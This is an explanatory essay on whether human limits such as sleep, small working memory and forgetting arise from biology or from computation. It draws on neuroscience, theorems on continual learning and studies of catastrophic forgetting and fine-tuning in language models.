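# Which Human Cognitive Limits Come from Biology and Which from Computation

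## Two kinds of limit and how to tell them apart

People forget, need sleep, hold only a few items in mind, do one demanding task at a time, think slowly and get tired. Some of these limits may come from the brain's living tissue. Others may come from the problems a mind has to solve, in which case a machine working on the same problems would have them too. Neuroscience, psychology and computer science all provide evidence for telling the two kinds apart. Researchers can now also check whether a human limit appears in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which have no cells.

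Sleep shows why the two kinds of limit can be hard to tell apart. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and the review *Genetic sleep deprivation* links cutting sleep short to infection, depression and cardiovascular disease, among other harms. A server running a language model needs power, cooling and occasional replacement parts, but it can answer questions at any hour. This shows that answering questions does not require sleep, but it doesn't show that the need for sleep is purely biological. A brain learns all day, whereas the model usually learns nothing lasting while it answers. If sleep is partly a requirement of continual learning, a machine that learned all day might need something similar.

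People often claim that AI thinks much faster than humans and that it never tires. They are assuming that slowness and fatigue come from the brain's material rather than from the computation it performs.

### Three classes of limit

A substrate artifact is a limit caused by the material a mind is made of, such as cells that need repair. A system built differently may not have it.

A computational necessity follows from the problem and the resources allowed, so it applies to any system in that situation, whatever it is made of. For example, a person or a computer looking for one name in an unsorted list of a million must, in the worst case, check every entry. Different resources can change the limit. If someone sorts the list beforehand, about twenty look-ups are enough.

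The design trade-off lies between the two. It is a limit that comes with a useful design choice, so removing it means giving up some of the benefit or using more memory, hardware or time. Musslick and Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, explain people's difficulty doing several tasks at once as a trade-off of this kind, in which tasks interfere with each other because they share the same internal representations. The mathematical analysis in *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017) supports this explanation. It found that even modest sharing sharply cuts the number of tasks a network can run at once without interference. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (2023) connects sharing with a benefit, compositionality, which is the ability to build new thoughts out of reusable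 parts. It suggests that this benefit may also explain why working memory, the short-term store people think with, is so small.

The three classes roughly match an older scheme by the vision scientist David Marr, summarised in *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026). Marr held that understanding an information-processing system requires asking what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical material it runs on. Necessities come from the problem, trade-offs mostly from the procedure, and substrate artifacts from the material.

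### How a language model works

Much of the machine evidence concerns language models, which take in text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The arithmetic in those layers uses the model's weights, the adjustable numbers (billions of them in large models) that hold its long-term knowledge.

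Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token. The program then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. This method is called gradient descent. For example, if a weight is 0.50, the error rises with a slope of 2 as the weight increases, and the step size is 0.01, then the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Training repeats these steps over enormous amounts of text. Because one set of weights stores everything the model has learned, training on new material can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

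A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Beyond its weights, it can draw on the text in its context window, the stretch it can read at one time, which serves as its short-term memory. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) notes that context windows have grown from thousands of tokens to millions.

Attention is the operation that brings information from elsewhere in the window to the token in hand. The word "bat" could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If "baseball" appears earlier, attention mixes some of that word's vector into the vector for "bat" and settles the meaning. The mixing is a weighted average. In the standard form, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, set out in full, each readable token $j$ gets a score $s_j$ for how well it matches the current token, and a function by the name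 of softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$\text{output}=\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the information token $j$ carries. (The shares $a_j$ are often called weights, but the model computes them afresh for each text.) If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the tokens' values are 10, 5 and 0, the output is about 7.9. Adding a fourth token that also scores 2 lowers the first token's share from 0.67 to 0.40, although nothing about the first token has changed.

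Networks with this kind of attention are called transformers, and nearly all modern language models use them. Older recurrent networks processed text one word at a time and compressed everything so far into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer keeps a separate record for each token.

### Four tests

The difference between fixed and growing memory illustrates the first test, which is to prove that a limit follows from the problem. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, considered the task of repeating a random string. Suppose the string has seven digits, so that there are ten million possible strings, and the memory can be in one million different states. When the string ends, the memory is in one of those states, and each state leads to one answer. The system can therefore repeat at most one million of the ten million strings correctly, so it fails on at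 least 90 percent. Whatever method the system uses and whatever it is made of, its error is at least 1 − |S|/D^L, where |S| is the number of memory states, D the size of the alphabet and L the length of the string.

Transformers escape this limit because their memory grows with the input, which takes more storage and computation for every token. In experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, they also learned to copy strings of up to 300 characters from about a hundredth of the examples that the best fixed-memory networks needed. So the limit is unavoidable for any system with a fixed memory, but an engineer who is free to choose another design can avoid it by accepting the extra storage and computation.

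A proof is the strongest of the four tests, but it holds only under its assumptions, and its conclusion can be true of people without explaining their limits. Seven random digits take about 23 bits to store. Cherniak's *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* puts the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, in the human cortex at about fifty trillion. The brain's total storage therefore cannot be what limits people to seven digits. Something must restrict how much of it they can use for the task, and the theorem does not identify what that is.

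Cherniak's own calculation has a similar gap. One way to check a set of beliefs for contradictions is to write out a truth table, with a line for every combination of true and false. Each independent belief doubles the number of lines. An ideal computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton could not finish the table for 138 beliefs within the age of the universe. This limit clearly doesn't come from brain tissue, but it applies to truth tables rather than to every way of checking consistency. If all 138 beliefs are plain statements about different things, with no "if" or "not" among them, anyone can see at once that they are consistent.

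Where no proof is available, researchers can check whether a system built differently has the same limit. Biologists reason this way about convergent evolution. Bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, which suggests that the problem favours that solution. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to specialisation in the brain, where language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning each draw on a different network. One explanation is that neurons use a lot of energy, and the brain saves energy by using only a small group of them for each task. Language models make a good comparison because nothing in their training penalises active neurons.

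Han and colleagues identified the 0.1 percent of artificial neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six models. On average, tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 percent of these neurons, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0 percent. Interfering with the neurons for one task cut accuracy by 25.9 percent on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains. The result shows that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. But all six models are transformers that learned from text, so another kind of intelligent system might not specialise. Specialisation is a feature rather than a limit, but the same reasoning applies to limits.

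A human limit that fails to reappear in a model is often more informative than one that does. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave classic memory tests to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated twenty, the longest list in the test, without a mistake. So a system that can look back at the whole list need not be limited to seven digits, though a system that cannot might still be. In the same study, telling the models to behave like forgetful humans made little difference on most tasks, but making them answer from a memory with only four entries brought their scores much closer to human ones.

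The third test is to remove the limit and see whether something else gets worse. If it does, a trade-off is likely; if not, the limit was probably an accident of how the system came to be. In animals, something else usually does get worse. *The quick are the dead*, a study of learning and survival in pheasants, notes that fruit flies bred to learn better lived shorter lives and competed less well as larvae. In people, according to *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, there is evidence that improving long-term memory can make working memory worse.

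Interventions have two weaknesses. An experimenter who finds no drawback may not have measured the right thing; a learning test would never have revealed the drawback in the flies. And a drawback, once found, may itself be biological. The review *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* points out that extra neural machinery takes up space and uses energy, but this is weak evidence that a machine would have the same drawback. Artificial networks allow a cleaner test, because an engineer can change one component and leave the rest alone.

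The last test is to compare species, and sleep is again the example. *The new science of sleep* reports that every carefully studied organism sleeps, including jellyfish and worms. The amounts differ enormously. According to *Divergent evolution of sleep in Drosophila species*, elephants, giraffes and cavefish can sleep less than an hour or two a day, and migrating birds can compress many hours of sleep into minutes. The evidence for the elephant figure is thin. *The missing cost of ecological sleep loss* explains that it comes from motion sensors in the trunks of two wild elephants, without brain recordings. Even so, sleeping for a third of one's life cannot be a requirement for animals in general. Whether computation itself requires some smaller amount remains open, because all of these species are made of cells.

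The best comparisons are between distantly related species. Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues (2021), in *Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations*, recorded from 362 neurons in two crows that had to remember coloured squares. Crows, monkeys and humans can hold a very similar number of colours in working memory, although the brain areas responsible are laid out differently in birds and mammals. This is evidence against the limit coming from the particular wiring of the mammalian cortex, but it could still come from neurons themselves. Variation within a species can also settle a question. Han and colleagues mention people who lost half of the brain to surgery early in life and developed close to normal abilities, so two hemispheres are not strictly necessary for human intelligence.

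### Two confounds

Language models complicate the reappearance test because they learn from human writing, so a human pattern in a model may be a copy. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, Janik (2023) gave the model GPT-J lists of simple facts, such as who owns a guitar, and later asked about one of them. GPT-J did best on facts near the beginning and the end of the list, as people do. Janik suggested that the architecture might work somewhat like human memory, or that people might arrange their texts to suit their own memories and the model might have learned this arrangement. He favoured the second explanation, on indirect evidence. In a related family of models, the advantage for the end of the list was missing from the smallest one and varied with the details of training, which would be unexpected if the architecture alone produced it.

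To rule out copying from human text, Chowdhury examined an untrained network with random weights and found that tokens at the start and end of the input had far more influence on the output than those in the middle. The first tokens have more influence because each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones, so the first tokens feed into everything after them at every layer. Wu and colleagues had proved that this effect strengthens with depth. The last tokens have more influence because transformers also pass each token's vector around every layer unchanged, which gives the last token a direct route to the output. Chowdhury measured influence and not correct recall, so Janik may still be right that human text contributes to what a trained model recalls, but text cannot be the full explanation.

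Chowdhury's explanation also illustrates the second confound, that similar behaviour can have different causes. Nothing obvious in a person memorising a shopping list corresponds to those two features of a transformer. The guide *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) adds that models are trained on far more language than any person encounters and may learn strategies that people never use. A matching curve is therefore weak evidence of a shared limit. The evidence is stronger when the same change, such as a longer list or more similar items, affects both systems in the same way and theory can explain why.

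### Limited time, computation and communication

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) takes three limits as given and asks what they explain, rather than where they come from. It derives much of what seems distinctive about human intelligence from them. People have limited time and must learn everything from well under a million hours of experience, so it helps to learn quickly from few examples. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity, so it helps to break problems into parts. They also have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another, and this makes language, teaching and institutions worth having.

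His example of limited computation is the Rubik's cube. A computer with a very large look-up table can solve any position in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, working through intermediate goals such as finishing one side, but their method fits in a booklet. Griffiths concludes that forming subgoals is "not a necessary part of intelligence", since a system with enough computation could plan all the way to the end.

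The three limitations affect AI to different degrees, and the limit on time mostly doesn't apply. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech. Time is still a limit where data are scarce, as in particle physics, or where a system must adapt to a new user before the user gives up on it.

Communication is also far easier for machines, because engineers can copy what one system has learned directly into another. This works best between copies of the same model. Engineers cannot simply copy weights between models with different designs, so those models may have to exchange messages much as people do.

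Limited computation is the human constraint that AI shares most fully. An AI's owners can buy more computing power, which no person can do for a brain, but the supply is finite and every answer uses some of it. Developments since 2020 fit Griffiths's reasoning better than his wording. Keller and Eisenmann describe models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, which improves their performance on logical problems. Breaking a problem into parts evidently helps machines too when they cannot do all the work in one pass.

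Griffiths gives the example of a space probe that would face all three limitations together. It has little power and a slow, narrow link to Earth, and must draw conclusions and act on its own. He expects such a probe to resemble human minds in some respects. If he is right, a human trait can have a biological origin and still be more than a substrate artifact. People have short lives and brains enclosed in skulls because of biology, but quick learning and some form of language could be useful to anything with the same limitations.

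## Losing old skills while learning new ones

A Spanish speaker who takes up Italian may start to mix the two languages, but a few Italian lessons do not erase the Spanish. In an artificial neural network, a few rounds of training on something new can erase what the network learned before. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) credits McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with bringing the problem to notice. Researchers already knew that new learning disrupted old learning in these networks, but they had not realised how badly.

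### The first experiments

McCloskey and Cohen's first network learned to add. According to Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989), it had 28 input units that encoded a problem such as 1 + 3, a middle layer of 50 units, and 24 output units that gave the answer. When the training program drew problems at random from the whole set, the network learned them all. McCloskey and Cohen then taught it more as a school would, training it on sums containing a 1 until it made no mistakes and then on sums containing a 2.

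After one round of training on the twos, the network's score on the ones fell from 100 percent to 57 percent, and after two rounds it fell to 30 percent. French reports that the score dropped to 20 percent within five rounds, 1 percent after ten, and zero by the fifteenth. Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network and got a similar result. Their version answered an average of 8.6 out of 16 problems correctly after one round on the twos and 2.8 after five.

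The second experiment allowed a direct comparison with people. In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had asked volunteers to memorise eight pairs, each made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal". The volunteers then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, so "dax" might now go with "keen". When asked for the first list again, they still got about half of it right. McLaren (1993), in *APECS*, points out that this was their worst result, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network lost nearly all of the first list after even minimal training on the second. The network gave adjectives from the second list even when signalled to recall the first, answering "keen" for "dax" instead of "regal".

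However, when McCloskey and Cohen alternated the two lists during training, the network reached 100 percent on both. It therefore had enough capacity for both lists, and its earlier forgetting came from the order of training.

### A network with two weights

A very small network shows how this happens. It has two inputs and two weights, and its answer is

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

In task A, the network must output 1 for the input (1, 1). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally, because both inputs contribute equally to the error, and stops at (0.5, 0.5). In task B, the network must output 0 for the input (1, 0), but it now outputs 0.5. The second input is zero, so the second weight has no effect on the error, and training lowers only the first weight, to 0. With the weights at (0, 0.5), the output for task B is correct, but the output for task A has fallen from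 1 to 0.5.

The weights (0, 1) would have solved both tasks. Training on B alone cannot find them, since B's error is the same whatever the second weight is. Alternating the tasks does find them:

| Last task trained | Weights | Answer to A (target 1) | Answer to B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | (0.25, 0.75) | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
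| A | (0.125, 0.875) | 1 | 0.125 |
| B | (0, 0.875) | 0.875 | 0 |

Each round halves the remaining error, and the weights close in on (0, 1).

How much one task interferes with another depends on how much their inputs overlap. Training on B moves the weights in the direction of B's input, so the change in A's output is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs, here 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. If the dot product is zero, the inputs are at right angles and there is no interference. Suppose task B had instead required an output of 1 for the input (1, −1). Starting from (0.5, 0.5), training would move the weights to (1, 0), and A's output would still be 1 + 0 = 1.

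In larger networks, the overlap that matters is mostly between patterns of activity in the inner layers. Many of the early remedies that French surveys reduce this overlap, for instance by letting only a few units respond to each input. But reducing overlap also limits how much learning about one input can help with another. When training on A moved the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), it also raised the answer to (1, 0) from 0 to 0.5. If 0.5 had been the right answer there, the network would have learned it without training on that input. If the inputs had been at right angles, learning about one could not have helped with the other. French reports that, in practice, networks with sparser activity forgot less but generalised less well to new examples.

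Researchers call the general problem the stability-plasticity dilemma. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as progress on the current task and stability as keeping or improving performance on past ones. A learner cannot know what mixture of old and new tasks it will face, so it cannot know the right balance between stability and plasticity. Training only on the latest task amounts to assuming that the learner will face only that task in the future.

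Learning new material disrupts old knowledge less when both follow the same rules. French describes experiments by McRae and Hetherington in which networks first learned a random sample from a highly regular domain. Learning later examples from that domain caused no catastrophic interference, because they required much the same weights as the earlier ones.

### What the theorems require

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) worked out what a learner would need to avoid forgetting altogether. Their learner is given tasks one after another. After each task, it keeps its weights and any other information it has stored, but it cannot return to old data that it did not keep. Each task has a pass mark, and the learner must always be able to pass every task it has been given so far.

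In the two-weight network, the weights that pass task A form a line, w₁ + w₂ = 1, and those that pass task B form another, w₁ = 0. The lines cross at (0, 1), the only point that passes both. A learner that stores only its current weights, (0.5, 0.5), has no record of the first line, so when B arrives it cannot determine which move would pass B while still passing A. Because the next task might be anything, the learner would have needed to store the whole line. Knoblauch and colleagues call the general requirement perfect memory. The learner must be able to reconstruct at least one example of every kind of solution that the tasks so far have not ruled out, though it need not keep the raw data.

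The theorem assumes that the learner must pass every task, and that the possible tasks are varied enough to single out any particular kind of solution. Real tasks may be far less varied, and a learner that is allowed to fail sometimes could manage with less.

Their other result is that finding weights in the overlap is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a manageable time. They derive this from results about intersecting polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, and give simple linear models as an example. The claim looks too strong for linear models, because a learner that has kept its data can write each data point as a pair of inequalities and use linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, to find weights that satisfy them all if any exist. Hardness is more plausible for deep networks, where the sets of good weights have much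 more complicated shapes. Even there, the order of the tasks doesn't cause the difficulty, because a learner given all the data at the start would have to search for the same overlap.

The memory requirement bears more directly on forgetting, and Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, put a size on it. Their learner studies *k* tasks in order. It can draw as many examples as it likes from the current task, but once it moves on it has only what is in its memory. At the end, its error on every task must be at most ε. They proved that for some families of tasks any such learner needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

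$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\epsilon}$$

Here *b* is the number of bits that describe one example, *d* (the VC dimension) measures how varied the possible rules are, and *k* is the number of tasks. One way to avoid forgetting is to train a separate learner for every task. The theorem shows that in these cases no method can use fundamentally less memory, so doubling the number of tasks roughly doubles the memory needed.

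In the proof's hard cases, every example in the early tasks has the label 1. The last task then adds many examples with the label 0 that closely resemble a few of the early ones, and the learner has to distinguish those few from the new examples. Nothing in the early tasks shows which examples will matter later, so the learner must keep details of them all.

If the learner can go back over the material, making *c* passes through the whole sequence, the factor *k*/ε shrinks to about (*k*/ε)^(2/*c*), apart from some slower-growing terms. With 100 tasks and a permitted error of 1 percent, eight passes reduce the factor from 10,000 to about 10.

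Neither paper rules out a system that keeps all its data. Such a system's memory grows with the number of tasks, as the theorems require, and it can go over old material as often as its owner will pay for. Storage is cheap, since a trillion tokens of text at four bytes each would fit on a single four-terabyte disk, but retraining on all of it after every new task is expensive. Knoblauch and colleagues add that some data are too sensitive to keep. In practice, developers often mix a sample of old material into the new, a method called replay, which the next section covers.

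### Forgetting in language models

A language model can lose old skills when developers fine-tune it, which means training it further for some purpose after its main training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion weights. They trained it on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested its old skills on six unrelated benchmarks, ranging from common sense to programming. Because gentler training settings can reduce both forgetting and learning, they trained dozens of versions and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.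 The old skills hardly changed as the new one improved with reinforcement learning, but they declined with supervised fine-tuning. The decline was sharpest when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

The best predictor of the loss was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(*y*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, and π(*y*) the probability after fine-tuning, then

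$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Suppose a question has two correct answers and the original model gives each half the time. A fine-tuned model that splits them 60 to 40 has a divergence from the original of about 0.02. One that splits them 99 to 1 has a divergence of about 1.61. Both fine-tuned models always answer correctly, but the second has changed far more than the task required.

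Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small image network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell odd digits from even, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Divergence on the digits accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, compared with 71 percent in the language models. They also calculated which set of correct labels would change the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from the answers the model trains on rather than from the method itself. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which mostly strengthens answers it was already likely to give.

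Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using four Llama and Qwen models with up to eight billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning again caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, even when the model imitated correct answers it had written before training. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented much of this forgetting. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in most of their tests.

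They also found a case where the order reverses and reinforcement learning loses more of the old material than supervised learning. In a simplified simulation, they represented a model's output as a bell curve that had to move from old material to new. With one curve, reaching 90 percent of the possible gain on the new material removed 0.64 of the overlap with the old under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement objective. With two curves, one could stay in place while the other moved, and the loss fell to 0.12 under the supervised objective and almost nothing under the reinforcement objective. So practising on its own answers protects a model's old skills only if the model can store the new ones separately.

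Supervised fine-tuning can also get some of this protection directly. Riemer and colleagues studied LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, in their case less than half a percent of the model's size. In their experiments, LoRA badly degraded the models' general abilities, even after short training on small data sets, because the added weights affect every part of the model's computation. This contradicts many practitioners' assumption that so small a change cannot do much damage. Adding a penalty on KL divergence and mixing some ordinary web text into the training data almost eliminated the degradation and required only modest extra computing.

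Divergence may not be the whole explanation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) studied the same three-billion-weight Qwen model as it learned to answer science questions. They identified 297 attention heads, the components that carry out attention, that the original model relied on for the task. After two passes through the data, the model still used 59.0 percent of them under supervised fine-tuning and 72.5 percent under reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its old skills, although its answers had diverged further from the original's.

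This does not refute Shenfeld and colleagues, who measured divergence on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old ones. The later study also applied reinforcement learning to the model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, so it did not compare two separate methods. Its results do suggest that a model's outputs can change a good deal while many of its internal mechanisms stay the same.

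*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) measured forgetting in almost 30 combinations of model and training, most of them public releases. The study tracked individual questions, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others has the same average score as before. It also corrected for guessing. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 60 percent both before and after training would be expected to turn about 5 percent of its answers from right to wrong through guessing alone.

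After these corrections, most of the forgetting was low to moderate. It was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models generally forgot less. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had similar effects, which seems to contradict the other studies, probably because the experiments differ. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on one narrow task and held everything else equal, whereas commercial developers mix many kinds of data and can adjust the training when a skill declines. The controlled studies show what causes forgetting, but the survey by Harmon and colleagues better indicates how much forgetting users encounter. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and are small by current standards.

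### Erased or out of reach

Some knowledge can remain after a learner starts giving wrong answers. In the two-weight network, training on B cut A's answer from 1 to 0.5, which would fail any strict test. But the second weight still holds a trace of A, so the network has only half as far to go to relearn A as one that never learned it and would answer 0. Someone who knew the order of training could recover the lost answer by doubling that weight. Training on a third task, C, which requires the input (0, 1) to give 0, lowers the second weight to 0. This returns the network to its starting weights, (0, 0), and leaves no trace of A.

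Relearning can therefore show whether a network has lost a skill completely or kept part of it. After training on the twos had ruined their network's performance on the ones, Hetherington and Seidenberg trained it on the ones again, together with an equally difficult set of new sums containing a 3. It relearned the ones faster than it learned the new sums. Its accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5 percent to 86.3 percent after three rounds and 97.5 percent after five, so it had kept some knowledge that the first test could not detect. French notes, however, that later work found cases of more severe forgetting.

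The same disagreement has returned with language models. Harmon and colleagues cite work on both sides. Kotha and colleagues (2024) concluded that fine-tuning distorts how a model infers which task it faces, without erasing its abilities, while Luo and colleagues (2025) reported real losses of knowledge and reasoning. Harmon and colleagues' own analysis includes an example of the milder effect. When asked who had been president of the United States, a model trained further on computer code gave a response and then continued into code, which sometimes contained the answer. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt helped. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the losses they recorded may therefore be failures to produce knowledge the model still has. Some of the gains may likewise come from the model getting better at producing answers it could already give.

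In the circuit study, the share of original attention heads in use under reinforcement learning rose from 69.8 percent after the first pass to 72.5 percent after the second. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that continued training can restore parts that earlier training had disrupted. A rise of under three points in one model is weak evidence, but the rise would be odd if earlier training had destroyed the original structure.

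New training can evidently hide old knowledge or destroy it. Brief fine-tuning probably hides more than it destroys, while long training on conflicting material can do both. The difference may not matter much to the user of a deployed system, since a skill that nobody can call up is of little use, but it matters a great deal for how hard the skill is to restore.

### Why people forget gradually

People learn new things on top of old ones all their lives, even though the brain also uses the same connections between neurons for different memories and skills. An influential explanation, which French attributes to McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, is that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records new experiences quickly. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and picks out what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus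 then passes new material to the neocortex a little at a time, so no single change overwrites much.

Another explanation is that people use context to keep tasks apart. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* gives the example of sorting fruit first by size and then by ripeness, where learning the second task does not overwrite the first. In a gated network, a signal for the current task controls which units are active, so the network's representations of the two tasks overlap less. McLaren had applied a related idea to the word lists. His modified network set aside a unit that responded only to "dax" and the first list together, and protected that unit's connections while learning the second list. It then remembered both lists without returning to the first.

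The comparison between people and networks was also somewhat unfair. Barnes and Underwood's volunteers had used language all their lives, while the network started from random weights. Most people also keep encountering what they learned earlier. For example, a child who moves on to adding twos still sees sums that include a one. Hetherington and Seidenberg's results suggest that even occasional reminders would restore most of what the network had lost.

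When those advantages are missing, brains can forget abruptly too. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They adjusted to the final change no faster than to the one before, as if they had never learned the 40-second interval. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports a similar effect in people learning movements. Volunteers showed catastrophic interference under some conditions but seemed immune under others, which suggests that a new motor memory becomes more secure after a period of consolidation.

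Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*. They gave people and artificial networks task A, then task B, then task A again. When the two tasks were similar, both people and networks learned B more quickly but did worse when they returned to A. Some people, whom Holton and colleagues call lumpers, gained more from the similarity and suffered more interference than others. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also found that similar but not identical tasks caused interference in both human brains and an artificial network. Orthogonal tasks did not interfere in the network.

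### How much of this limit is necessary

Some forgetting is unavoidable for any learner of fixed size. No setting of the two weights can satisfy A, B and C together, since B and C require both weights to be 0 and A requires them to add up to 1. A bigger network could learn all three, but some longer list of tasks would exceed its capacity too. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng proved that the same holds for learners that see each task only once. If the tasks can be arbitrary, the learner's memory must grow with their number, or it will lose some of what it learned. This limit is computational, so it applies to brains and machines alike. Nobody has shown that people run out of memory capacity, though, so it is not known whether the limit explains any ordinary human forgetting.

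The sudden collapse that McCloskey and Cohen found happens when a learner with shared connections trains on one thing at a time, without revisiting the rest. The same network with the same weights learned both word lists when they alternated the lists. The collapse can also happen in animals, as it did in the rats.

The milder interference that people notice in daily life, such as confusing an old phone number or a second language with a newer one, falls between these cases. It looks like the result of a design trade-off. Sharing connections between similar tasks speeds up learning but exposes the older task to damage, while separating them protects the older task but loses the speedup. Holton and colleagues provide unusually good evidence for this, because making the tasks more alike sped up learning and increased interference in both people and networks, and the arithmetic of overlapping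 inputs predicts both effects.

Biology restricts the remedies for this forgetting. A company that has kept its training data can pay for the extra storage and computing time to retrain a model on all of it. A person has no such archive of past experience, so they can go over old material only if they encounter it again or their brain reproduces it from memory.

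## Replay and offline consolidation in brains and machines

Neuroscientists also use the word "replay" for patterns of brain activity from an earlier experience that recur spontaneously, often during sleep or quiet rest. Such replay may serve the same function in a brain as retraining on old material does in a network. It is less clear whether either process requires a break from new input.

### A fast store and a slow store

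*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) gives the best-known account of what replay does, based on a fast-learning hippocampus and a slow-learning neocortex. The theory explains why damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but leaves remote ones intact. Each time the hippocampus reinstates a memory, the neocortex's connections change slightly. A remote memory consists of those accumulated changes, so it can survive the loss of the hippocampus. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) note that the theory drew on earlier ideas by David Marr.

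A small calculation shows why a single store would struggle. Suppose a driver keeps an estimate of how often a car park has free spaces and updates it every day:

$$\text{new estimate}=\text{old estimate}+\eta\,(\text{today's outcome}-\text{old estimate})$$

The outcome is 1 if there are spaces and 0 if the car park is full, and η is the learning rate. If the estimate is 0.9 and the car park is full today, a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the estimate to 0.891, which is reasonable after one bad day, while a rate of 0.5 lowers it to 0.45. General patterns therefore require slow learning. But the driver also has to remember where the car is this afternoon, a fact that came up only once. A memory store that moves one percent of the way towards each new fact would hardly register it.

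Replay lets the slow store learn from one-time events by presenting them repeatedly. But repeating one event on its own would skew the estimate. Replaying the bad day 69 times in a row at a learning rate of 0.01 also lowers the estimate to 0.45, while mixing it with plenty of ordinary days keeps the estimate near 0.9. McClelland and colleagues therefore argued that the neocortex can find the structure in a set of experiences only if it learns each one gradually and interleaves it with the others. The hippocampus holds the new material in the meantime.

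Kumaran told R&D World that the theory inspired parts of the networks that learned to play Space Invaders and Breakout at a human level. Those networks stored recent play in a memory buffer and trained on it in shuffled order. This helped them learn more from each game and kept any one unusual run of events from dominating what they learned.

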